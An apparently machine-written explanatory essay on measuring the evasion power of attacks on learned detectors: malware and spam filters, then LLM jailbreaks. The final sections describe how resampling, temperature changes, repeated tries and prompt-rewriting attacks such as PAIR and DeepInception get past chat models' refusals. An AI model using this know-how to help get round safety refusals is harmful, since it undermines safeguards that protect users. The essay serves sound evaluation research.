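# Measuring and comparing the evasion power of adversarial attacks on learned detectors

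## What an evasion attack is and what measuring its power would mean

A learned detector is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that sorts inputs into malicious and harmless. Mail providers use such detectors to catch spam, companies to catch phishing pages, and antivirus products to catch malware. An evasion attack alters a malicious input so that the detector labels it harmless, while the input still does what its maker wants. Altered spam still advertises, for example, and altered malware still runs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces attacks on learned spam filters back to 2004. Researchers have built a great many evasion attacks since then, but measuring how powerful each one is has proved harder than building new ones.

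### A malware filter and its mistakes

A company's mail server might use a filter to check every attached program before anyone can open it. Without running the program, the filter reads properties such as the file's size, the system libraries the program calls and the text inside it. A trained model turns these into a score between 0 and 1. If the company sets the threshold at 0.8, the filter blocks a program that scores 0.93 and delivers one that scores 0.74.

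Researchers often study filters of this kind using EMBER, a public collection of file data that comes with detectors trained on it. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released an edition with more than 3.2 million files, each described by up to 2,568 numbers. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and harmless if none did, even on a second scan a month or more after the file first appeared.

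A false negative is a malicious file that the filter labels harmless, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that get through. A false positive is a harmless file that the filter labels malicious, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it blocks. Since harmless files usually far outnumber malicious ones, even a small false-positive rate can block many of them. If the company receives 100,000 harmless programs a day, a rate of 1% means 1,000 wrongly blocked files a day.

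That pressure tends to determine where the threshold is set. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses only harmless files to set it, choosing the score that 0.5%, 1% or 2% of them exceed, and then measures how much malware also exceeds that score. Allowing fewer false alarms means detecting less malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that the original EMBER model detected over 98.2% of malware at a false-positive rate under 1%, and over 92.99% at a rate under 0.1%. Even without an evasion attack, then, the model missed less than 2% of malware at the looser setting and up to about 7% at the stricter one.

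A detector can miss far more than that without an attack. When Košťál and Jureček ran a later EMBER model on real malware sorted by family, it caught 42.1% of the unmodified files. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had caught at first. Some of those files may have been made to evade detectors, and others may just have been new. A false-negative rate counts all of these misses without separating them by cause.

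Isolating an attack's own contribution requires scoring the same file before and after the attack. For example, a malicious file might score 0.93 originally and 0.74 after someone modifies it, while still doing its harm. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, built this into its test by using only malware that every detector in the comparison caught in its original form.

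Evasion happens at test time, when training is over and the attacker can change only the detector's input. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples so that the detector itself comes out wrong. Both can raise the measured evasion rate. When Košťál and Jureček added mislabelled files to a training set, amounting to 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. That increase came from the corrupted training data, so it should not be counted as evasion capability, meaning an attack's power to get malicious inputs past detectors.

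### Goal, knowledge and capability

An attack's success depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Evasion is easier for someone who may rebuild a file from scratch than for someone who may only append a few bytes, and easier for someone who can read the filter's code than for someone who can't. A threat model is a statement of these conditions. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) sets one out in three parts, and McFadden and colleagues still describe their attacker under the same headings.

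In an evasion attack, the attacker's goal is to get the detector to accept malicious inputs. This goal can range from targeted (a particular file has to get through) to indiscriminate (any file will do). Biggio and colleagues wanted the goal expressed as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of malicious inputs that the detector mislabels.

An attacker's knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters, as well as the feedback the detector gives, such as a label for each file. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the altered inputs against a substitute model and then uses them on the real one.

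Capability is the attacker's control over the data. It covers whether the attacker can change training data or only test inputs, how many inputs and which ones, which features, and by how much. For malware, the modified program must also still work.

Once all three parts are fixed, Biggio and colleagues argued, the best attack follows as the solution to an optimisation problem. They worked this out for a spam filter. Each email is a list *x* of ones and zeros, one entry per word, showing which words it contains. The filter has a weight *w* for each word, adds up the weights of the words present, and treats the email as legitimate if the total, plus a constant, is below zero. The attacker knows every weight and may add or disguise at most *n* words. The best altered email *x′* is then the one that

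minimises Σ *wᵢx′ᵢ*, subject to Σ |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *n*.

For a filter this simple, an evaluator can find the exact answer, so the result shows the worst that any attacker within these limits could do. This is rarely possible for more complicated detectors, so evaluators run whatever attacks they have.

Attacks are hard to compare when they differ in capability, meaning the set of changes each may use. McFadden and colleagues separate this set from an attack's strategy for choosing among the changes, and they criticize earlier studies for often introducing a new set and a new strategy together. If such an attack beats an older one, nobody can tell whether it had a better strategy or just better changes to choose from.

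### What a measure of evasion capability was supposed to do

In 2016 there was no accepted way to measure an attack's evasion power. In *A Survey on Security Metrics*, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) reviewed the existing measures of vulnerabilities, defences, threats and the overall security of computer systems. They found that researchers studying evasion typically ran an attack and reported the resulting false-positive and false-negative rates. They thought the ideal would be to measure the evasion capability of the attack itself, which would let people compare the power of two attacks and could "possibly" serve to compute the damage that evasion causes. They called this aspect of security "far from understood", and their summary table listed its existing measures as "no nontrivial metrics defined".

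Comparing attacks and computing damage are quite different jobs, and a measure could be good for one and useless for the other.

Comparing attacks requires a way to order them by power, but not units or a way to say that one is twice as strong as another. Pendleton and colleagues list measures that order other kinds of attack. One counts the zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the defender does not yet know about) that an attacker needs to compromise a target, and the attack that needs fewer is more powerful. This measure can compare any two attacks, because any two counts can be compared. Another measure uses the set of routes by which an attack can reach its goal. One attack is stronger than another if it has all of the other's routes and at least one more, but the two can't be ordered if each has a route that the other lacks.

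Evasion looks more like the case of the routes. Suppose we run two attacks, A and B, on the same 1,000 malicious files against the same filter. If A gets every file through that B does, plus another hundred, A is stronger on this test. But suppose A gets 600 files through and B gets 500, with only 300 in common. A has the higher count, yet B works on 200 files where A fails, and someone with one of those files would want B. Even comparing the counts is meaningful only if both attacks faced the same filter at the same threshold, with the same changes allowed.

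Ranking attacks is not enough to estimate the damage they do, because A could outrank B by one infected computer or by ten thousand. To estimate damage, one must be able to multiply the measure by the number of malicious files that attackers send and by the harm each one does, so the measure must refer to the detector in use and the files being sent to it. Pendleton and colleagues hoped for a single framework that would take in the power of an attacker and the power of a defender and compute the outcome, which goes well beyond a ranking.

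They also argued that one should often treat a security measure as a random variable, because the defender never knows for certain what the attacker has. The distribution matters a lot when measuring damage, because an average of ten infections a month could mean ten every month or 120 in one week of the year, and a company would prepare very differently for the two.

### Robust detector, strong attack, dangerous attacker

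If an attack gets 30% of its altered files past a company's filter, that rate is evidence about how robust the filter is, how strong the attack is, and how dangerous the attackers are, but it is not enough to determine any of them. For example, if the company raises its blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 to reduce complaints, the rate might rise to 45% even though the attack hasn't changed.

The results of McFadden and colleagues show how much the readings can differ. They gave every attack the same set of permitted changes, at most twenty submissions per file, and the chance to prepare on a stand-in of the same type as the target. Their own attack, REPLICANT, learns a strategy by trial and error. APG, an older attack, ranks changes by their effect on the stand-in's score. The last column is a control that chooses changes at random. Each number is the percentage of malware files that evaded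 detection.

| Detector | REPLICANT | APG | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (a simple linear model) | 99.1 | 99.1 | 74.2 |
| RAMDA (a neural network) | 99.9 | 64.5 | 82.6 |
| DRMD (trained by reinforcement learning) | 90.2 | 25.2 | 16.8 |
| Average over all seven detectors tested | 96.6 | 77.7 | 62.6 |

A low success rate may mean that the detector is good or that the attack suits it badly, and testing with only one attack can't distinguish the two. Against the detector DRMD, APG had a success rate of 25.2%, while REPLICANT reached 90.2% under the same rules. With APG's result alone, DRMD would have seemed fairly robust. Even 90.2% is only a lower bound on how often DRMD can be evaded, since a better attack may exist.

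APG's results are no steadier as a measure of the attack. APG ties with REPLICANT against the SVM, so a test on that detector alone would make the two look equally strong. Whether APG is stronger than random choice depends on the detector. It beats random choice comfortably on average, but the average hides that it loses to random choice by 18 points against RAMDA.

Ordinary error rates are an even worse guide to robustness. In the spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues compared eight filters, combining two kinds of model with four vocabulary sizes. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well, so a designer could have picked any of them. As the attacker changed more words per email, their performance fell at very different speeds, reaching zero between 30 and 50 words. A logistic regression model with a 20,000-word vocabulary performed clearly better than the rest throughout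 the decline.

The danger an attacker poses is a separate question, because it depends on what people do, and to whom. A strong attack can be nearly harmless in practice. Košťál and Jureček cite tests in which an attack called AMG evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time. Against the commercial antivirus products on VirusTotal, which are closer to what protects people's computers, its evasion rate was 2.31% on average, and a version that made its changes at random did better, at 11.65%.

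Weak attacks, which would probably score poorly in a table like the one above, can still do real harm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods of the research literature. In another case, according to US federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud scheme.

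The number of malicious files that get past a detector also depends on how many are sent, which isn't a property of the attack. The detector released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of malicious test files at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it misses 5.52%. If the company's filter did equally well, someone who sent it 100,000 similar, unaltered malicious files would get about 5,520 through. Someone with an attack that works nine times in ten, but only 50 files to send, would get about 45 through. The second person has far more evasion capability, but whether they are the bigger worry depends on what the 45 files do and where they end up.

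## What an error rate leaves out, even when it is measured perfectly

Researchers usually judge an attack by the error rate they measure when they use it. If a detector misses 45% of malicious files under attack A, and a detector misses 50% under attack B, then B looks stronger. Assume that every success in those counts is genuine, so each altered file still does its harm and the detector really did label it harmless. To get from "raises the error rate more" to "is stronger", one still needs four premises:

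1. The attack caused the errors.
2. The comparison would come out the same wherever the defender set the threshold.
3. A stronger attack always produces a higher rate.
4. The rate is a property of the attack, so it carries over to other detectors and other data.

Each of these fails in published experiments.

### Errors the attack did not cause

Suppose researchers test attack A on detector 1 and attack B on detector 2, using the same 1,000 malicious files.

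| | A on detector 1 | B on detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Files missed before the attack | 50 | 300 |
| Files missed after the attack | 450 | 500 |
| Final error rate | 45% | 50% |
| Share of caught files that the attack got through | 400 of 950 (42%) | 200 of 700 (29%) |

Attack B ends with the higher error rate, but detector 2 was already missing 300 of the files before the attack. Of the files the detectors caught before the attacks, A got 42% through and B got 29%.

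Reporting the increase in evasion rate instead of the final rate helps, but the increase can be absolute or relative. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) measures what a second attack adds to a first, and gives the example of an evasion rate that rises from 0.01 to 0.1, which is an increase of 9 percentage points, or 900%. In the table above, A's increase is 40 points, or 800%, and B's is 20 points, or 67%. The relative increase depends heavily on how low the rate was to begin with, so it makes any attack tested on a good detector look stronger.

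Some attacks in published tables evaded detection no more often than unaltered malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks on detectors trained on two datasets, and included a row for unaltered malware. On the APDS dataset, the detector missed 11.7% of unaltered malware and the same share of malware altered by two of the attacks. On the other dataset, Drebin500, the detector missed 5.6% of unaltered malware but 0.0% of malware altered by the MalGAN attack, so MalGAN made the malware easier to catch. The most extreme case was a defence that switches off features at random. It weakened the APDS detector so much that 85.6% of unaltered malware got through, and six of the twelve attacks evaded detection less often than that.

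The usual repair is to count only inputs that the detector caught in their original form:

success rate = (inputs caught before the attack and missed after it) ÷ (inputs caught before the attack).

*SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that recognise targets in radar images, calls the same idea the "fooling rate". It notes that other researchers call it the attack success rate, and that it was originally called the error rate. In malware research too, a rate's name doesn't reliably show how it was calculated. *PhantomCall* (2026) counts only files whose score initially reached the detector's threshold, whereas *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides by all the files submitted to the detector. Attack B would score 29% by the first method and 50% by the second. *Adversarial Co-Evolution* and *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) both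 report an "evasion rate", but the latter first discards any files that the detector had already misclassified.

It is easy to convert between the two if a paper gives the detector's ordinary accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the identity

accuracy under attack = accuracy without attack × (1 − success rate),

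where the attacker alters only inputs that the model classified correctly. For detector 1 this is 0.95 × (1 − 0.42), or about 0.55, and for detector 2 it is 0.70 × (1 − 0.29), or about 0.50. The final figure therefore mixes how good the detector was with how much the attack did to it.

If the attacker alters every file, some files that the detector had missed will become detectable. When Košťál and Jureček altered malware sorted by type, 23,239 files that EMBER had caught got past it, but 218 that it had missed became detectable. If attack B had exposed 20 of the 300 files that detector 2 was missing, the detector's 500 final misses would include 220 new ones, and the attack's success rate would be 31%, not 29%. An evaluator has to track each file to see this, because the total numbers of misses before and after the attack would be the same.

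Even then, 42% and 29% are rates on different sets of files. Detector 2 catches only 700 of the 1,000, probably the more blatant ones, and those may be harder to disguise. Košťál and Jureček saw a similar pattern with EMBER, where the files with the highest original scores had the smallest score drops under attack and were the hardest to get past the detector. B may therefore have been tested on harder files. This is a good reason to use only malware that every detector in the comparison catches, as McFadden and colleagues did.

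A file that the detector first caught can also get through for a reason that has little to do with the attack's design. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested detectors built so that adding content to a file should never make it look less malicious. An attack that only appends content should have had a 0% evasion rate against them, but some files got through because altering them removed their end-of-file markers. Finding this cause takes more than a comparison of altered and unaltered files. It also requires a control that alters the files in the same way but with meaningless content.

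Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, looked for this kind of gap more generally. They used explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature of an input pushed the model towards its answer, to check whether the features the attacker changed were responsible for the wrong label. The link was weak for an average of 45% of the adversarial inputs per model, and an average of 36% of the individual changes pushed the model towards the correct label. Some of the weak links may reflect errors in the explanations, which are also estimates. The evasions still count, but a high evasion rate is poor evidence that an attack works for the reason its designers had in mind.

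### The same attack at another threshold

Defenders tend to set the blocking threshold high to avoid false alarms. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this makes evasion easier, because the attacker only has to bring a file's score below the threshold, not make the file look harmless.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 malicious files once, and the company then considers three thresholds for its filter. Assume that the alterations never cause the filter to catch a file it would otherwise have missed.

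| Threshold | False-positive rate | Missed before | Missed after | Share of caught files that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 40 | 300 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 100 | 550 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 200 | 700 | 62.5% |

The success rate more than doubles even though the altered files are the same in all three rows. Counting only the files that the detector initially caught does not prevent this.

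The threshold can also change which of two attacks evades the detector on more files. Suppose a second attack works very well on some files and barely affects the others, so that 400 files end up below 0.80 and 450 below 0.90. The first attack got 300 files below 0.80 and 550 below 0.90, so the second attack is more successful at the lower threshold but less successful at the higher one.

This matters because researchers often test at a higher false-positive rate than defenders would use. Joyce and colleagues give their detector's headline result at a false-positive rate of 1%, but note that many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. An attack tested at 1% will probably evade the same detector more often at 0.1%.

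*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) measured the effect in the other direction, by lowering the threshold above which PDFRATE, a detector of malicious PDF files, blocks a file. The threshold is normally 0.5. The paper's attack, EvadeHC, makes random edits to a file and keeps the most promising versions. It succeeded on 100% of files with the threshold at 0.45, on 68% at 0.40 and on 35% at 0.35. Yet PDFRATE's developers had reported that moving the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 made almost no difference to ordinary accuracy, because most unaltered files score very close to 0 or 1. An attack that stops at the first version the detector accepts will tend to leave altered files just under the threshold, where lowering it slightly catches them.

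One response is to average over thresholds. For their spam filters, Biggio and colleagues used the area under the curve that plots the detection rate, TP, against the false-positive rate, FP, for false-positive rates between 0 and 10%:

AUC₁₀% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, taken from FP = 0 to FP = 0.1.

A perfect detector scores 0.1. This measure avoids picking one threshold, but a company has to pick one. If it can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, only one hundredth of the curve's range matters to it, and an attack that lowers detection only there would hardly change the score. The attack's success rate at the company's threshold is more useful to it than an average over the whole range.

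### When every attack reaches 100%

EvadeHC, a simpler random search called BiRand, and an even cruder search called SeqRand each got all 500 malicious PDFs past PDFRATE at its normal threshold. All three also reached 100% evasion against a second detector, Hidost, but finding one evading file for Hidost took EvadeHC 5 minutes on average, BiRand 40 minutes and SeqRand 6.7 hours.

A harder test can separate attacks that tie on an easier one. With PDFRATE's threshold at 0.45, EvadeHC and an older attack, EvadeGP, both scored 100%, while BiRand scored 91%. At 0.35, EvadeHC scored 35%, EvadeGP 26% and BiRand 5%. In both tests the experimenters also limited each attack to about 2,500 queries per file, which may explain some of BiRand's fall from 100% to 91%. But the limit was the same at both thresholds, so lowering the threshold caused the gap between EvadeHC and EvadeGP.

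Changing the data can have the same effect. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, seven of the twelve attacks tied at 100% on APDS, including one that chooses its changes at random. On Drebin500 the same seven ranged from 15.0% to 32.8%.

A weak attack can also get a nearly perfect score. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, compared published results for attacks on image classifiers. The SSAH attack fooled undefended classifiers on 99.96% of images from a standard test set. On a model trained to resist attacks, the error rate was 21.32% under SSAH and 46.99% under another attack, A³. The model already got 15.08% of unmodified images wrong, so SSAH added about 6 percentage points and A³ about 32. The paper concludes that results on undefended models are not a meaningful measure of an attack's quality. That seems right for comparing strong attacks,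 though testing on undefended models can still rule out attacks that fail even there.

### An opponent who changes the data

As with APG, an attack's rank can change when the detector and dataset do. On Drebin500, MalGAN scored 0.0%, below another attack, BCA, at 12.7%, but on APDS it scored 77.1% to BCA's 13.7%. Each dataset had its own trained detector, so one can't separate the data's effect from the detector's in these figures.

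For ordinary errors, the right approach is to hold the detector fixed and collect a large, representative set of test files. Methods such as cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the collected data into training and test sets, assume that the data the detector receives in use follow the same distribution as the data collected during its design. Biggio and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption. If it holds, a larger test set brings the measured error rate closer to the true one.

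Attackers deliberately break the assumption that future inputs will resemble the data used to measure the error rate. They look at what the detector blocks and send something else, and nobody can predict how many of them will do so or which method they will choose. Collecting more of the old data then gives a more precise estimate of the error rate on old inputs, but doesn't show how often the detector will fail on the new ones.

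Biggio and colleagues modelled the malicious inputs in use as a mixture of altered and unaltered ones. If *a* is the share that attackers alter, it follows that

false-negative rate in use = *a* × (rate on altered inputs) + (1 − *a*) × (rate on unaltered inputs).

An ordinary test set gives only the rate on unaltered inputs, and an experiment with an attack gives the rate on altered inputs for that one attack. Neither gives *a*, which the attackers determine.

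Their experiment on identity checks shows how much this can matter. The system compared a person's face and fingerprint with stored records and combined the two scores. At a threshold where it accepted 90% of genuine users, it wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors. The researchers then simulated impostors with a perfect copy of one of the two traits. At the same threshold, the system accepted 10% of impostors with a copied face and about 70% of those with a copied fingerprint. The researchers acknowledged that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. But if just one impostor in a hundred had a perfect copy of the fingerprint, the system would accept 0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.8%, of all impostors, which is eight times the rate measured in the ordinary test.

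Biggio and colleagues recommended simulating attacks before deploying a detector, as a what-if analysis. Each simulation shows what would happen if attackers used a particular method on that detector with similar inputs. The result depends on the detector and the inputs too, so it is not a property of the method alone.

### A score relative to unmodified inputs

Fenaux and Kerschbaum proposed a different correction for the errors a model makes even without an attack. They describe an attack as a game. The defender trains a model, and the attacker alters an input using whatever information is available under the threat model. A check called a distinguisher tests whether the alteration is allowed, for instance whether it is too small for a person to notice. If the input passes, the model labels it, and the attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the label the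 attacker wanted.

The expected share of games that the attacker wins, ξ, is the usual success rate. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call it deceiving, because it rewards attacks on models that already perform poorly. They therefore imagine the same game played with unmodified inputs, which the attacker wins with some rate ξ₀ simply because the model makes mistakes. Their relative performance score is

score = ξ² − ξ₀².

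It runs from −1 to 1, and it is negative when the attack does worse than leaving the inputs unchanged. In the example with two detectors, attack A scores 0.45² − 0.05² = 0.20 and attack B scores 0.50² − 0.30² = 0.16, so A now ranks above B. MalGAN's result on Drebin500 becomes slightly negative, as it should.

The squares are harder to justify. Fenaux and Kerschbaum write that they believe the score is fairer than the success rate, with or without ξ₀ subtracted, but they don't derive it. The formula equals (ξ − ξ₀) × (ξ + ξ₀), which is the attack's gain multiplied by the sum of the two rates. The same gain therefore scores higher on a worse model, which is a milder form of the problem the score was meant to fix. For example, an attack that raises the error rate from 5% to 50% adds 45 points and succeeds on 47% of the inputs the model had been getting right. An attack that raises it from 50%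 to 71% adds only 21 points and succeeds on 42% of those inputs, yet it scores higher, at 0.254 against 0.248.

The choice of correction affects real comparisons too. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list results for an attack called ACG on several defended image classifiers. One model's error rate rose from 47.08% on unmodified images to 74.34% after the attack, and another's rose from 37.44% to 69.58%. ACG did better against the first model by the final error rate, but better against the second by the relative score, with 0.344 against 0.331. Its success rate is about 51% against both models if one counts only the images they originally classified correctly and assumes that the attack corrected no mistakes.

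On a single detector with a single set of inputs, ξ₀ is the same for every attack, so the score ranks attacks in the same order as the plain error rate and can't break a tie at 100%. The score also still depends on the threshold. In the company's three rows above, the same altered files would score 0.09, 0.29 and 0.45.

The score also requires the error rate on unmodified inputs, which many papers on attacks don't report. For several attacks, Fenaux and Kerschbaum had to take the figure from another paper that had tested a model of the same design, and for others they couldn't calculate a score.

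### What error rates can still settle

Someone could accept all these criticisms and still defend error rates. If two attacks use the same malicious files against the same detector at the same threshold, and both are allowed the same changes and the same number of tries, then the one that gets more files through is the stronger attack in that setting. On this view, the problem is comparing rates from different tests, not the error rate itself.

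The choice of score matters a great deal when comparing detectors, but it can't change how two attacks rank within one test, provided neither attack exposes files the detector was already missing. Suppose the detector misses *m* of *N* files before either attack and *x* after one of them. The increase is *x* − *m*, the share of previously caught files that get through is (*x* − *m*) ÷ (*N* − *m*), and the relative score is (*x*² − *m*²) ÷ *N*². With *m* and *N* fixed, all three rise whenever *x* does.

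Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, set a similar limit on the use of a related measure, the area under the curve of a model's accuracy as the attacker is allowed larger changes. A smaller area means a more effective attack, but the area also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack, so they warn against comparing it across models whose initial accuracies differ.

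For some purposes, the uncorrected rate is better. A company that wants to know how much malware will reach its staff has to count every miss, including files its filter would have missed without any attack.

The error rates of two attacks, ACG and A³, can be compared directly because both were tested on the same twelve defended models from RobustBench, a public collection for such tests. A³ had the higher error rate on eleven models and ACG on one, but the gap was always less than one percentage point. A³ averaged 42.13% and ACG 41.70%. This is decent evidence that A³ is slightly stronger against models of this kind. It doesn't show whether A³ would also win against a malware filter, or whether the difference would matter to anyone defending one.

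Such conditions are unusual. Cinà and colleagues complain that researchers test their attacks on different models, with different measures and different amounts of computing power. Of the papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared, only the two that introduced A³ and ACG used an existing evaluation framework.

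## When two attack success rates can be compared

A malware filter either blocks a file or delivers it, so an evaluator can count evasions from the filter's output. Counting is harder with chatbots. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a chat model is partly a detector of such requests. A jailbreak is an evasion attack that rewords a harmful request, or surrounds it with other text, so that the model answers. But the answer may be useless or off topic, and the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on another. Researchers therefore need a judge, which is a person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and a rule for how many attempts to allow. They then report the attack success rate, usually the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, and use it to rank attacks.

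### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use a medical trial to explain the problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these figures as estimates of the true survival rate among future patients, which is called the estimand. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the estimands would differ, and recruiting more patients would not make the comparison any fairer.

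For a jailbreak, three choices fix the estimand. The success criteria, *s*, define which responses count as harmful. The distribution of goals, *D*, describes the requests an attacker might make. The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's access, resources and number of tries. For a single try, the estimand is

*a* = the probability that *s* counts the response as harmful, for a request drawn from *D* under conditions *C*.

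An experiment approximates *s* with a judge and *D* with a finite list of requests. Two success rates are then comparable if each validly measures its estimand and the estimands match, so that a difference between them would be evidence about the attacks.

Papers use "attack success rate" for different quantities and often don't state which one they are estimating. Some test an attack on the same requests they used to tune it, and others test it on new ones. Some require one wording to work for every request, while others allow a different wording for each.

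### 392 tries against one

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how the model picks its words, without changing the request. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to the chat model Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how the team calculated each figure. For Generation Exploitation, the team generated 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that response. For GCG, the team generated one response per request after 500 steps of search.

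The extra tries could account for the whole gap. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. These figures are not evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better attack, though it may be. A fairer test would give GCG 392 tries too, using strings from different steps of its search.

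Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. The single-try success rate on Llama 2 13B stayed at around 20% under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose substantially as they raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

The average chance of success can stay the same while its spread across requests changes. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If instead each of the 100 requests has a 20% chance on every try, the rate is 20% after one try but almost 100% after 49. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 somewhat closer to the second pattern. Many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one, while the chance fell for many others.

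Sending the same unmodified request many times is a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks that used the same requests and about 50 tries, the best attack on this model reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their results are not strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses. Even so, a 60% success rate after 50 tries is not evidence that an attack's rewording helps.

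The effect does not depend on an unusually high temperature. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B at the default temperature of a popular program for running such models. None succeeded with one try per request, but with 100 tries, 50% did according to their most demanding judge and about 42% according to an informal check by hand.

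They also showed that the number of responses each attack is allowed can reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, had a 32% success rate with only one. When both were allowed up to five, DeepInception's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

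If both attacks get the same number of tries, their success rates estimate the same quantity, but which attack does better can still depend on the number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that makes small random edits to the text of a request did worse than the other on a single try but overtook it within 15 tries.

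They explain such crossings by the spread of chances across requests, which they model with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After a large number of tries *N*, the success rate is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α controls how quickly further tries pay off, and it is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many tries divides the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by about 2.5. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. A curve of success against number of tries is more informative than any single point on it,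 and this makes the curve much cheaper to draw.

Many attacks also come in several versions. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine versions of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps refining the prompt. Against the model Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 69% of requests, the versions averaged 39.7%, and at least one of the nine succeeded on 88%. For 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a code, the same three figures were 81%, 15.9% and 100%. They propose reporting the gap between best and average as a share of the best, which is 0.425 for PAIR and 0.803 for the coded attack. An attacker who can try every version should care most about the share of requests on which at least one succeeds. But trying nine versions also means making at least nine attempts, so part of the rise from 69% to 88% may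 come from repetition rather than differences between the versions.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the estimands do match. The judge can still distort the comparison. Let TPR be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and let FPR be its false-positive rate, the share of failures that it counts as successes. A single try gets counted as a success in one of two ways. Either it really succeeded, with probability *a*, and the judge recognised this, or it failed, with probability 1 − *a*, and the judge made a mistake. Adding the two gives

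expected reported rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate in two tests and still create a difference between their reported success rates. In their example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two chat models, so *a* is 0.5 for both, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the expected reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These numbers imply the following error rates.

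| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With model A the judge's mistakes are mostly missed successes, and with model B they are mostly false alarms.

Judge errors can also reverse the ranking of two attacks on the same model. Some attacks add nonsense strings to a request. These may confuse the model into producing rambling text that sounds harmful but isn't, and a judge can easily mistake this text for a success. If attack A truly succeeds 55% of the time and attack B 45%, and the judge makes the errors in the table's first column on A and those in its second column on B, the reported rates would be 49% for A and 57% for B, so B would wrongly rank above A.

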